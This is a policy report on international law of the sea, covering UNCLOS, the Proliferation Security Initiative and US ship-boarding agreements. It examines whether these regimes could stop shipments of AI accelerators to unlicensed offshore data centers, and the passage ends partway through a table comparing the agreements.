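# High-seas interdiction regimes as models for stopping hardware shipments to offshore AI clusters

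## Who may stop a ship on the high seas, and what a floating data center is

Interdiction means stopping a shipment in transit by diverting, boarding or searching the ship, or by seizing its cargo. Since 2003 states have set up several arrangements for interdicting ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. One is the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal partnership of governments. The United States has also signed ship-boarding agreements with individual flag states, the states where the ships are registered. A 2005 protocol to the SUA Convention, a treaty on crimes against shipping, added offences and a boarding procedure for weapons transport.

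Companies now want to put AI data centers on the water. The chips, generators and people for a platform far out at sea would mostly have to get there by ship, so a government that wanted to stop an unlawful platform might turn to high-seas interdiction regimes. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for this, so applying these regimes to AI hardware means inferring from treaties written with missiles, toxins and nuclear material in mind.

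### Zones and flags

Most of the law comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, or UNCLOS (United Nations, 1982). The United States is not a party, but the US National Academies' *The International Legal Framework* describes most of the convention's provisions as customary law, which binds the United States anyway.

The rules change with distance from the coast. A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from the coast. The exclusive economic zone extends from there to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast. In this zone the coastal state controls the fish, the seabed resources and energy production from water, currents and winds. Under Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it also has the exclusive right to authorize and regulate artificial islands, as well as installations and structures that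 serve an economic purpose. It does not control passing traffic, because foreign ships keep their freedom of navigation in the zone. Everything farther out is high seas, and no state may claim sovereignty over it.

Article 87 opens the high seas to all states, including land-locked ones, and lists what they may do there: navigate, fly over, lay cables and pipelines, fish, carry out research, and build "artificial islands and other installations permitted under international law". A state that wanted to host a data center in mid-ocean would rely on the last of these. It would still have to show due regard for other states' interests and follow the rules on the continental shelf. In some places the shelf extends beyond 200 nautical miles, and the coastal state controls installations above it.

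Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under the flag of one state only and is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas, except where treaties expressly provide otherwise. Other states' police and navies have no general power over it, even if they object to its cargo. The ship may not change flags during a voyage unless there is a real transfer of ownership or change of registry.

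Article 94 requires a flag state, in return, to keep a register of ships, exercise jurisdiction over the master, officers and crew, and ensure such things as seaworthiness, manning, training and the prevention of collisions. The detailed duties concern safety and have little to do with cargo. If another state has clear grounds to believe that a flag state has neglected its duties, it may report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate and, "if appropriate", remedy the situation. Making a report does not give the other state a right to board the ship.

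Each state also decides which ships it will register. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but it does not define the link or penalize its absence. This allowed open registries, often called flags of convenience, to develop. They accept foreign owners, and the largest belong to Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. A ship registered in Liberia can have a Greek owner, a manager in Singapore and a Filipino crew, and on the high seas it is still under Liberian jurisdiction.

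The flag state, whose permission is usually needed to board a ship, may have no stake in the cargo and no warship nearby. But a few open registries hold so much of the world's merchant tonnage that an understanding with them covers many ships.

### The right of visit

Article 110 starts from a prohibition. A warship that meets a foreign ship on the high seas "is not justified in boarding it" unless there is reasonable ground for suspecting one of five things:

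- the ship is engaged in piracy;
- it is engaged in the slave trade;
- it is making unauthorized broadcasts, and the warship's state is one of those with jurisdiction over them;
- it has no nationality;
- it really has the same nationality as the warship, whatever flag it shows or refuses to show.

Article 110 does not list weapons cargo as a ground for boarding, so it would not allow a warship to board a properly registered freighter even if the captain knew for certain that the freighter was carrying centrifuge parts.

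The treatment of drugs shows that the drafters limited boarding powers deliberately. Article 108 obliges all states to cooperate in suppressing drug trafficking at sea, yet it lets only the flag state ask others for help against its own ship, and Article 110 does not list trafficking as a ground for boarding. Article 88 reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, but it grants no boarding power, and it would be odd to read one into it when the drafters listed the grounds so carefully in Article 110. Since that list excludes weapons and narcotics, it certainly doesn't cover computer chips.

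Article 110 begins with an exception for interference under "powers conferred by treaty", so states can agree among themselves to permit more boardings. A flag state can also always consent to a boarding of its own ship. Informal partnerships do not create new boarding powers. The National Academies committee concluded that the Proliferation Security Initiative was useful for cooperation but had created no legal authority where none existed before.

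Even where a ground exists, the right is narrow. The warship may send a boat under an officer to check the ship's right to fly its flag. If suspicion remains after the document check, the officer may examine the ship further, but "with all possible consideration". If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation for any loss. Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked, authorized government craft may exercise this right. Ships that a state owns or operates solely for government non-commercial service are completely immune, which would matter if a government ran the supply ships for its own offshore cluster.

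The law treats boarding, searching, detaining and seizing as separate acts, though news reports often run them together. Boarding puts officers on the ship. Searching means examining the ship and its cargo, including the inside of containers. Detaining keeps the ship, cargo or crew from leaving while somebody decides what to do with them. Seizing takes the ship or cargo into official custody, often so that a court can order its forfeiture. Authority for one act does not include authority for the next. Article 105 of UNCLOS separately allows any state to seize a pirate ship, arrest those on board and let its own courts decide the penalties. No article of UNCLOS does the same for a weapons shipment, so a boarding party that found one would need some other legal basis for keeping it.

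Coastal states also have the right of hot pursuit under Article 111. If a foreign ship breaks a state's laws while in its ports or territorial sea, that state's warships may chase it onto the high seas and arrest it there. The pursuit must begin while the ship is still in those waters or in the contiguous zone, the belt beyond them where the state may enforce customs and a few other laws. It must be continuous, and it ends when the ship reaches the territorial sea of its own or a third state. The coastal state therefore cannot use this right against a ship carrying smuggled chips if the ship leaves these waters before a pursuit begins.

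### Floating data centers in late 2026

A floating data center is computing equipment housed on a ship, barge or moored platform. No large one is operating yet, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world's first large floating data center* (December 2026).

The best-documented project is planned for a river in Texas, where the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries and the Texas developer Mousterian intend to moor two 50-megawatt (MW) units near the bank and connect them to the local grid. They chose sheltered inland water to reduce the risk from hurricanes. Mousterian Corporation (2026) announced an engineering contract in August. The construction contract has not yet been signed and depends on a lease with a large US cloud company, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*. Samsung has spoken of starting commercial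 operation by the second quarter of 2028. ABS (2026), a classification society that checks ship designs against technical rules, has given approval in principle to a larger 200 MW design.

Japanese companies are developing floating data centers at the quayside. The shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines is working with Hitachi, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* (2026). TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Mitsui plans to build a new ship or convert an old one, moor it in port and power it from shore or from a separate power vessel. A rival group under the shipping company NYK has set up a small demonstration in Yokohama. ServerNews' *Пришвартованные серверы* describes a platform of 25 by 80 metres with containerized servers, batteries and solar panels, and dates the start of tests to March 2026.

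Less is public about Singapore's two entrants, Keppel and Seatrium. Mediasat lists Keppel among the companies with projects but gives no size or site. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) compares four developers, including Seatrium, which builds offshore rigs and vessels, in a field that ranges from 30 MW modular barges to 200 MW concepts. In South Korea, Hanwha Ocean has shown a 60 MW design. China already has a 24 MW data center running off Shanghai, but it is underwater rather than floating.

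Somewhat farther out, Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* advertises barges of 75 to 100 MW for coastal waters, powered by gas-fired vessels moored alongside and later by marine reactors. BIC Magazine's *Kalypso Offshore plans offshore natural gas-to-AI infrastructure partnership* describes a plan by two American companies to put modular data centers on gas platforms in the Gulf that are due for decommissioning. So far the companies have promised only to evaluate the idea.

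Only a few developers plan to operate far from the coast. Panthalassa, of Portland, Oregon, raised $140 million in May 2026 for steel structures 278 feet long that would drift untethered in the Pacific and run AI chips on wave power. It intends to test its next system before starting commercial deployment in 2027. The Scottish company Mocean Energy wants to place floats far offshore, powered by waves and sun and connected to land by satellite. Its trial unit produced about 10 kilowatts, TechSpot reports, and each commercial node is supposed to supply about 500. Mocean also describes clusters of up to 100 megawatts, which would take 200 such nodes. Its chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that the floats "would basically be invisible" from land.

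Those targets come from companies raising money and should be discounted. According to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports*, the NYK group chose the quayside because access, telecommunications and independent power remain hard problems in open water. Nearly all projects with substantial capacity are planned for rivers, ports or coastal waters, where a government has full authority and can stop a delivery without relying on the law of the high seas.

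The legal status of a floating data center is unsettled. *From Server Farms to the High Seas*, a National Law Review article on insurance, notes that one could resemble a vessel, an offshore installation, a floating structure or some hybrid of these. Jurisdiction depends largely on the classification. If a data center counts as a ship, it has a flag state and the rules on boarding apply to it. If it counts as an installation, the coastal state has jurisdiction over it within 200 nautical miles. Farther out, and off any continental shelf, the high-seas part of UNCLOS has no provision like Article 60 that assigns jurisdiction to a particular state.

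In at least one business plan, floating data centers would be run much like ships. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* reports that Samsung has discussed a model with a Greek shipowner in which shipowners would buy the platforms and lease out the capacity on long contracts, much as they charter tankers. If that model is widely adopted, floating data centers may well end up in the same open registries as the tankers, though this is a guess.

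### Del Complex

The BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, an offshore data center that people still bring up, was never a real project. A group called Del Complex announced it in autumn 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report the training of powerful AI models. The cluster was to be a solar-powered barge in international waters with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its own security force and the status of a "sovereign nation state". The post drew over 2.2 million views, and some outlets reported it as a real project, including Tom's Hardware in *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean*.

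Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* showed that Del Complex was not a real AI company and that its barge was fake. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation" and sold crypto collectibles and clothing. Images on its website contained the garbled text typical of AI generation. When Vice wrote to Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer who listed himself as a researcher there, he answered in character.

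Crispin has disputed the word "satire." According to DatacenterDynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*, he said that Del Complex was a legally recognized corporation where he worked full-time. A job advertisement on LinkedIn also seems to have drawn real applicants, but none of this shows that a barge exists.

The legal idea behind the stunt was also backwards, because a recognized state's flag would protect a barge from foreign navies better than a declaration of sovereignty. A barge that declared itself a sovereign state and flew no such flag would probably count as a ship without nationality, one of the few kinds of ship a warship may board under Article 110.

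### Terms, and an example shipment

An accelerator is a chip specialized for training and running AI models. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022. A newer chip with three times the H100's performance counts as three H100-equivalents. The unit does not directly measure electricity use. As chips become more efficient, the same power supply supports more H100-equivalents.

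DatacenterDynamics put the power needs of the Del Complex barge at about 100 MW. That fits 10,000 of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, with eight chips in each, rather than 10,000 single chips, and works out at roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 10 MW supply would run at most 8,000 H100s, and fewer if it also had to power the cooling.

"Unlicensed" means operating without an authorization that an applicable national or international rule requires. No international license for data centers exists today, so a platform can be unlicensed only where some state's rules apply to it. A coastal state's rules clearly can apply inside its exclusive economic zone. For example, a company that moored a data center installation 150 nautical miles off a coast without the coastal state's permission would lack an authorization required under Article 60. Beyond 200 nautical miles, leaving aside the continental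 shelf, Article 60 no longer applies. A license requirement there would have to come from the law of the flag state, the law of states with authority over the operator or the chips, or a future treaty.

Suppose a merchant ship in an open registry loads several thousand accelerators at a foreign port and sails for a 10 MW platform moored more than 200 nautical miles from any coast and beyond any continental shelf. A government that regards the platform as unlicensed knows about the cargo and has a warship nearby. Nobody has built a platform of that size so far out.

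Stopping a shipment is easy in port, where the state can open every container if its own law allows. Its sovereignty extends 12 nautical miles out to sea, but foreign ships passing through have a right of innocent passage. In the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state's powers concern resources and installations, which do not include a container of servers in transit. If the ship broke export or customs law before leaving and a patrol vessel is already chasing it, the patrol vessel can continue the chase under the right of hot pursuit.

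Once the ship is on the high seas with nobody in pursuit, a warship can follow it, hail it by radio and ask the master where he is going. Because the ship is not engaged in piracy or the slave trade, makes no broadcasts and is properly registered, the warship's government must ask the flag state for permission to do anything more.

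## How the Proliferation Security Initiative works and what it has stopped

In December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. American intelligence had tracked the ship from North Korea toward Yemen and tipped off Spain. The boarding party found Scud ballistic missiles under thousands of bags of cement. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) reports that the ship held 15 complete missiles, 15 warheads and oxidizer for missile fuel. Belcher's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2011), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports 12 missiles and dates the episode to November.

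Spain needed nobody's permission to board. Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, and the So San displayed no flag. North Korea's registry contained no ship of that name either. (Belcher calls the ship Cambodian and the Congressional Research Service calls it North Korean, so its papers were evidently in a poor state.)

Keeping the missiles was harder. International law at the time did not make it a crime to ship them, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that neither Spain nor the United States had a legal basis for seizing the cargo. Yemen said the missiles were its own and reportedly promised not to pass them on or buy more from North Korea, and the ship sailed on with everything aboard. Belcher puts more weight on politics, arguing that Washington accepted Yemen's assurances because it valued the country as a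 partner against terrorism. Both explanations may be true, but a better law on seizure would have fixed only the legal problem. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the outcome would clearly have been different if the Proliferation Security Initiative had already existed.

### A pledge to use existing powers

According to Belcher, American officials first considered more ambitious options. The United States could have started boarding ships without the flag state's permission, hoping the practice would become customary law, but other states might have called this an act of war. It could also have sought a new treaty or an amendment to UNCLOS, but that would have taken years, and the United States had little influence over changes to UNCLOS because it had never ratified it. Officials settled for a political pledge by like-minded governments to make fuller use of their existing powers.

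President George W. Bush announced the initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, with eleven founding states and no agreed text. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the effort, apparently wanted it to cover boardings on the high seas without flag-state consent. Many of the partners, and other American officials, vehemently opposed this. France wanted more references to international law and more time. Bolton replied that a non-binding text would be easy to change later, though according to Belcher he never intended to change it. He announced the result on 4 September 2003.

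The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (the copy on the initiative's website dates from 2018) has four parts. In the first, participants commit to interdicting, alone or together, shipments of weapons of mass destruction, "their delivery systems, and related materials" to or from governments or groups "of proliferation concern". The participants involved in each case decide which governments or groups are of concern because they are trying to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, or are trading in them or in related materials.

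In the second part, participants promise to exchange information quickly, keep one another's secrets, and commit resources to interdiction. In the third, they promise to review and strengthen their own laws, and to work to strengthen international law "when necessary".

The fourth part lists the specific actions. The principles do not specify the legal power for each one, so it is listed in the right-hand column below, based on the general law described earlier.

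| What a participant promises | Power it already had |
|---|---|
| Not to carry such cargoes, and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction carry them | Authority over its own agencies, people and companies |
| To board and search ships flying its own flag, in its own waters or outside other states' territorial seas, and to seize such cargoes | Flag-state jurisdiction |
| To "seriously consider" letting other states board and search its ships and seize such cargoes | A flag state's freedom to consent |
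| To stop and search suspect ships in its internal waters, territorial sea and contiguous zone, and to set conditions on ships entering or leaving its ports and waters | Coastal-state and port-state powers |
| To make suspect aircraft land for inspection, or refuse them overflight | Sovereignty over airspace |
| To inspect suspect ships, aircraft and other transport when its ports or airfields serve as transshipment points | Sovereignty over territory |

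The text limits every action in the table to what the state's own law and international law permit. For a suspect ship on the high seas, the important promise is the one about consent, and it is weak because a flag state can keep it by seriously considering a request and then refusing.

States come closest to claiming a new power in the promise about coastal waters, which is hard to reconcile with the right of innocent passage and with a state's limited powers in the contiguous zone. A state that stopped a freighter passing by on its way to another country's port would have to justify this under the law of the sea, because the principles do not provide a legal basis.

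### From the tip to the cargo

Judging by the principles and the known cases, an operation usually starts with intelligence about a particular consignment, ideally down to the ship and the container. The government with the intelligence then looks for another government that has authority or influence over the shipment, such as the flag state, the country where the shipowner does business, or the state whose port comes next on the route. The Congressional Research Service calls the method a "broken tail-light scenario" because officials look for any lawful reason to intervene, like a police officer who stops a suspect's car over a minor defect. When a ship passes through the Suez Canal, for instance, the authorities there have a chance to delay it and find a reason to board.

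Participating states usually try to get the ship into a cooperative port. A boarding party on the high seas can read the manifest and question the master, but it can hardly unload a container ship to reach one box at the bottom of a stack. Customs officers in port have cranes and specialists, and domestic law gives them authority over the ship.

What happens to the cargo then depends on the port state's law. If that law prohibits the goods or their export to the buyer, officials can seize them. If it does not, they may have to release them, as happened with the So San. Weapons-related goods often have legitimate uses too, and Belcher notes that the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do not make trade in such dual-use goods a crime. She adds that some states have strong criminal codes on this and others have weak ones.

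Participants practise the sequence in exercises. Singapore hosted its version, Exercise Deep Sabre, in 2016 and again on 28 and 29 October 2021. Three New Zealand personnel took part virtually in 2021, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5790 Exercise information* (2026). The next Deep Sabre is due in 2027.

New Zealand's Exercise Maru, held in Auckland from 16 to 18 November 2026, followed the steps closely. VOA's *뉴질랜드서 30개국 ‘대량살상무기 확산 차단 훈련’…대북 제재 결의 이행 강조* (2026) reports that the New Zealand navy intercepted a ship playing a smuggler in Waitematā Harbour, with help from the US Coast Guard, Australian forces and New Zealand customs. A second phase tested the response if the ship had reached port. The foreign ministry ran the exercise with the defence force, customs and the maritime authority, according to TG&VN's *New Zealand đăng cai diễn tập an ninh hàng hải* (2026).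 A real case would need all of these agencies, probably within hours.

### Two ships and some numbers

The initiative's best-known success is the interception of the BBC China, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. In October 2003 it was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. The parts came from Malaysia through the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. The ship sailed from Dubai through the Suez Canal. The United States reportedly asked the German shipping company to divert it to Taranto, in southern Italy, where officials searched it and found the parts. American officials later cited the seizure as one factor in Muammar Gaddafi's decision to give up Libya's weapons programs.

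The owner agreed to change course, and Italy had authority over the ship once it was in an Italian port, so nobody had to storm it or invoke the right of visit. Neither Belcher's account nor the Congressional Research Service's mentions the flag state. A shipment of accelerators could probably be stopped the same way if the carrier had an office, a bank or other customers in a country that wanted it stopped. A carrier that worked only for the offshore platform would have less to lose by refusing.

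It is unclear from the public record how much credit the initiative deserves for the BBC China interdiction. The Congressional Research Service reports that some Bush administration officials claimed it as a success for the initiative, while others argued that it belonged to a separate operation. The initiative's principles were about a month old at the time, but the United States, Germany and Italy were all founding members, and their recent promise to cooperate may have made it easier to coordinate.

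In the second case, in 2011, the United States suspected that the MV Light, a Belize-flagged ship, was taking illicit parts from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize had signed a ship-boarding agreement with the United States in 2005 and gave permission to interdict. According to Belcher, the United States held back for political reasons, but the ship gave up the voyage and returned to North Korea. Press reports added that the crew had refused to let sailors from an American destroyer aboard. Nobody inspected the cargo, so nobody outside the governments concerned can say whether the suspicion was right. By following the ship, the destroyer may have stopped an illicit shipment without a search, or it may have stopped a lawful voyage.

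Beyond these two, the record consists mostly of totals. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited the initiative in 2005 with 11 interdictions over nine months. In June 2006 Under Secretary of State Robert Joseph spoke of "roughly two dozen" occasions in the year to April, and the following month he said the initiative had helped to interdict more than 30 shipments. He said these included exports to Iran's missile program and equipment related to heavy water for its nuclear program. Five years later, Belcher put the running total at more than two dozen. The figures do not fit together well, probably because some are counts of occasions and others are counts of shipments that the initiative had "helped" to stop.

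### Members, absentees and recent activity

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 endorsers, the same figure VOA gave in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service counted 105 countries and the Holy See in 2018. Much of the growth since then came in 2024. Publicnow's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative*, which reproduces a US government notice, describes Tonga as the 115th endorser and the ninth of that year.

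China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Egypt, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Iran are not on the initiative's list of participants. Several of them matter for their location alone, such as Indonesia, which lies along the Strait of Malacca, and Egypt, which controls the Suez Canal. Russia is also missing, although it joined in May 2004 and later sat on the group of about 20 states that plans the initiative's exercises. The list includes no explanation for its absence.

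Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the three largest ship registries, have all endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, as has Malaysia, one of its early critics. But the initiative has no secretariat or budget of its own, and each state decides how much to do after endorsing.

The Proliferation Security Initiative has been fairly active lately. The *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes Exercise Pacific Shield, in which experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces held drills off the Boso Peninsula, and Japanese agencies practised port procedures in Tokyo Bay. The tabletop sessions also covered newer concerns, such as cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", meaning know-how sent by email or carried in a person's memory. The initiative's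 *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists another exercise in France that year, along with regional meetings for the Balkans and for the Nordic and Baltic states. Exercise Maru, the twelfth in the Asia-Pacific series, drew about 150 experts from 30 countries in November 2026.

The initiative's exercises are easier to document than its interdictions. A New Zealand patrol in 2026 gives some idea of what enforcement at sea can look like, though it supported UN sanctions on North Korea and was not part of the initiative. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* reports that the frigate Te Mana covered about 180,000 square nautical miles, monitored seven vessels of interest and broadcast 60 radio warnings. Its task was to report suspected sanctions-breakers. Security Council resolutions backed the patrol, but no navy would have that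 backing today against a ship carrying AI hardware.

### The dispute over effectiveness

Supporters mostly cite the initiative's speed. The founders agreed on the principles about three months after Bush's speech, whereas UNCLOS took decades to negotiate. Belcher adds that the meetings and exercises gave officials contacts in other governments and a shared idea of how to carry out an interdiction, and that the initiative influenced later law, including the 2005 protocol to the SUA Convention. Because heads of government had made the pledge, Washington could also remind them of it when it wanted a favour. The United States later signed binding ship-boarding agreements with several open registries, which Belcher thinks were easier to negotiate because the pledge came first.

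These claims are plausible but hard to check, partly because operational details are often secret. The Congressional Research Service points out that governments stopped weapons shipments before 2003, so some of the interdictions in the official totals might have happened without the initiative. A rise in interdictions could also reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programs, recommended that the Defense and State Departments adopt indicators to measure results. Even Belcher, who calls the initiative a success, wants participants to report their interdictions to one another, with sensitive details removed.

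Critics also complain that the initiative targets selectively. Its founders debated whether to name the states and groups of concern and decided against it. North Korea and Iran were the obvious targets, but a fixed list would have limited the participants' options, and many private smugglers were unknown anyway. As a result, participants choose their targets case by case and may treat friendly buyers more gently, as happened with Yemen in the So San case.

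The initiative also does not cover government planes and ships, which other states cannot lawfully interdict. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this gap with a case from the summer of 2002, when, according to press reports, a Pakistani military aircraft picked up missiles in North Korea.

The initiative seems to have made cooperation quicker among states that already wanted to cooperate. There is little evidence that it has changed anyone else's behaviour. The best example is the Light, but that case also involved a destroyer and a binding agreement with Belize.

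### The legal objections

China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Russia questioned the initiative's legality at the start. They worried about sovereignty, and some asked why they should trust a country that had not ratified UNCLOS to respect the law of the sea. Russia and China feared the initiative would amount to a blockade of North Korea, and North Korea said it would treat any action against it as an act of war. Others objected that a small group had written the rules and then presented them to everyone else as finished.

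Defenders of the initiative usually reply that its text allows participants to act only within existing international law, which on the high seas means asking the flag state for consent. Belcher considers the initiative fully consistent with UNCLOS. She recommends that the United States ratify the convention, partly because this would expose the critics' legal argument as a pretext if China and Indonesia still stayed out of the initiative. American military leaders have also argued that staying outside the convention makes it harder to recruit participants.

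This convincingly answers the charge of illegality, at least for the high seas, but it does less to address the underlying suspicion. Bolton apparently wanted boardings without consent, and the principles commit participants to work on strengthening international law, which a wary government could read as a plan to widen the right to board later. In 2004 China insisted on removing the word "interdict" from Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to control weapons-related goods. Since China objected to the word even in a UN text, the lack of a UN mandate cannot have been its only objection to the initiative.

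Malaysia objected to the initiative at first but later endorsed it, which shows that objectors can change their position. China's position matters more for AI hardware, because China is a large market for accelerators and would have reason to oppose any precedent for stopping chips at sea.

### Could the principles reach accelerators?

An accelerator is not a weapon of mass destruction or a delivery system, so the case for interdicting one would have to rest on "related materials", a phrase the principles leave undefined. During the negotiations, the participants looked to the lists of three export-control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. They wrote only a generic description, to keep their options open. A government could therefore argue that accelerators are related materials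 when somebody intends to use them for a weapons program. That argument would be reasonable for chips bound for a North Korean laboratory that designs nuclear warheads.

The argument fails for the offshore platform in the earlier example because the principles also require a recipient or sender "of proliferation concern", meaning one that is trying to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or is trading in them. A company that trains a general-purpose model without a license is doing neither, however dangerous the model might be. The answer might change if there were evidence that the operators were using the model to design a pathogen as a weapon, because that effort would bring the shipment within the principles whether or not they had a license. This is an inference from the wording, since no participant appears to have tested it on computing hardware.

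Generators and cooling equipment are even harder to bring under the initiative's principles, since they are further removed from any weapon. The principles cover cargoes, so they do not apply to crews, including technicians on a supply boat.

Participants could agree to a wider reading of the initiative's text without a treaty procedure, because it is only a political pledge. The agenda has already expanded to include cryptocurrency and intangible transfers, though only as they relate to weapons of mass destruction. Belcher argues that reopening even a non-binding text is difficult in practice because it puts the original consensus at risk. Many of the 116 endorsers signed up to stop nuclear smuggling and might not welcome a campaign against unlicensed data centers.

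A separate statement of principles for AI hardware would avoid that problem. Belcher recommends copying the model for other cross-border issues, as the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism did in 2006. She thinks such pledges suit problems on which agreement is growing, but are a poor choice where they would require a controversial reinterpretation of the law. An AI pledge that asked governments to search their own ports and answer boarding requests quickly would not require reinterpreting the law, but it would need some agreement on which shipments are unlawful. For that, the drafters of the 2003 principles could rely on decades of weapons treaties and control lists.

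## Ship-boarding agreements that arrange consent in advance

A ship-boarding agreement is a bilateral treaty in which a flag state sets out in advance who will receive a boarding request, how long they have to answer and, in some cases, what follows if they don't. These agreements go further than the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose endorsers promise only to consider such requests seriously. The United States signed eleven ship-boarding agreements between 2004 and 2010, nearly all with open registries.

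### The model from drug enforcement

The State Department web page *Ship Boarding Agreements* describes these treaties as modeled on similar arrangements against drug smuggling, which build on Article 17 of the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking. Under Article 17, a state with reasonable grounds to suspect another party's ship of trafficking may ask the flag state to confirm the ship's registration and then to authorize action. The flag state may permit a boarding, a search and, if the search turns up evidence, further measures against the ship, the people on board and the cargo. It may also attach conditions or refuse.

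Parties to the convention must name an authority to handle such requests and must respond "expeditiously". But Article 17 sets no limit in hours, and silence does not count as consent, so a patrol ship could shadow a freighter for days while waiting for a ministry to reply. The article also requires parties to consider bilateral or regional agreements that would improve the procedure, and the United States concluded many of these with Caribbean states. Some also cover territorial waters. Under a shiprider clause, for example, a local officer sails aboard a US Coast Guard vessel and can authorize it to act in their country's waters.

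The United States and Liberia drew up a drug agreement in 2004, *Cooperation to Suppress Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*, posted online by Liberia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its boarding article matches the one in the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) almost word for word. The weapons agreement refers to proliferation instead of illicit traffic and allows four hours for an answer instead of two.

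The drafters had a harder time defining the cargo. They could take the definition of illicit drug traffic from the 1988 convention, whose parties must make trafficking a crime, but they had to write their own definitions for weapons. Those definitions determine whether an accelerator could ever be covered.

### Following a request

Suppose the freighter in the earlier example flies the Marshall Islands flag and carries centrifuge parts for a secret nuclear program instead of accelerators. A US Coast Guard ship meets it 300 nautical miles from land.

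The agreement applies only to a "suspect vessel", which Article 1 defines as a ship in commercial or private use that officials have reasonable grounds to suspect of "proliferation by sea". This means carrying weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or related materials to or from states or groups of proliferation concern. The United States therefore needs some evidence about the recipient as well as the cargo. The definition excludes ships on government service, and Article 3 excludes Marshall Islands ships leased without a crew (a bareboat charter) and temporarily registered in a country outside the agreement. For those ships, the United States would have to ask that country for consent instead.

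The freighter must also be beyond every state's territorial sea. It can be in an exclusive economic zone, so the procedure is available from 12 nautical miles off any coast.

If the master claims Marshall Islands nationality, the Americans send a request to the islands' Commissioner of Maritime Affairs. The American contact is the Commandant of the Coast Guard, and both sides must be able to handle requests at any time of day. The request should give the basis for the suspicion and the ship's name, position, home port, ports of origin and destination, and, if known, its International Maritime Organization number, a permanent identifier. The Americans may ask orally but must confirm in writing as soon as possible. The commissioner's office must acknowledge the request immediately by fax or email.

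Once it has done so, the office has four hours to say whether the ship is on its register. If it is, the Marshall Islands may board with its own officers, authorize the Americans to board, board jointly with them or refuse. The agreement does not require a reason for refusing. If the office cannot verify the registration in time, it may allow the boarding anyway or deny that the ship belongs to the Marshall Islands. After a denial, the ship would probably count as stateless unless it could show another nationality.

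If no response comes within the four hours, the United States "will be deemed to have been authorized" to board the ship, inspect its documents, question the people on board and search it, an arrangement known as deemed consent. The wait makes little difference in mid-ocean, where the Coast Guard can follow a freighter for the 60 nautical miles it covers in four hours at 15 knots. It could matter a lot near a coast, because the freighter might enter a state's territorial sea, where the procedure no longer applies.

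A flag state may also be able to avoid deemed consent in two ways. The four hours start when it acknowledges a request, so never acknowledging one would breach the agreement but might also prevent the period from starting. It could also confirm the ship's nationality and ask for more time to decide about the boarding. That would presumably count as a response, and the text sets no separate deadline for the decision. A small flag state probably wouldn't do this to the United States for long, but it might if another powerful government were pressing it to refuse.

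If the Marshall Islands does not answer, its deemed consent covers only boarding and searching the ship. If the boarding party finds the centrifuge parts, the Americans need further authorization from the Marshall Islands to detain the ship. The Marshall Islands also keeps the first claim to jurisdiction over the ship and its cargo.

### How the agreements differ

Liberia signed the first agreement in February 2004. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States must ask permission for each boarding, but no answer within two hours counts as consent. The company that runs Liberia's ship registry gives consent as the country's agent, MarineLink reports. Panama accepted the same two-hour rule in May, and a White House statement welcomed the signing (American Presidency Project, 2004).

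The Bahamas negotiated more cautious terms, with no clause that treats silence as consent. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008), the Bahamian authority must confirm or refute a ship's nationality within two hours of the first request and do its best to answer quickly on everything else.

| Flag state | Date signed | Time to answer | If no answer comes |
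|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 11 February 2004 | 2 hours | Counts as consent |
| Panama | 12 May 2004 | 2 hours | Counts as consent |
| Marshall Islands | 13 August 2004 | 4 hours from acknowledging the request | Counts as consent to board and search |
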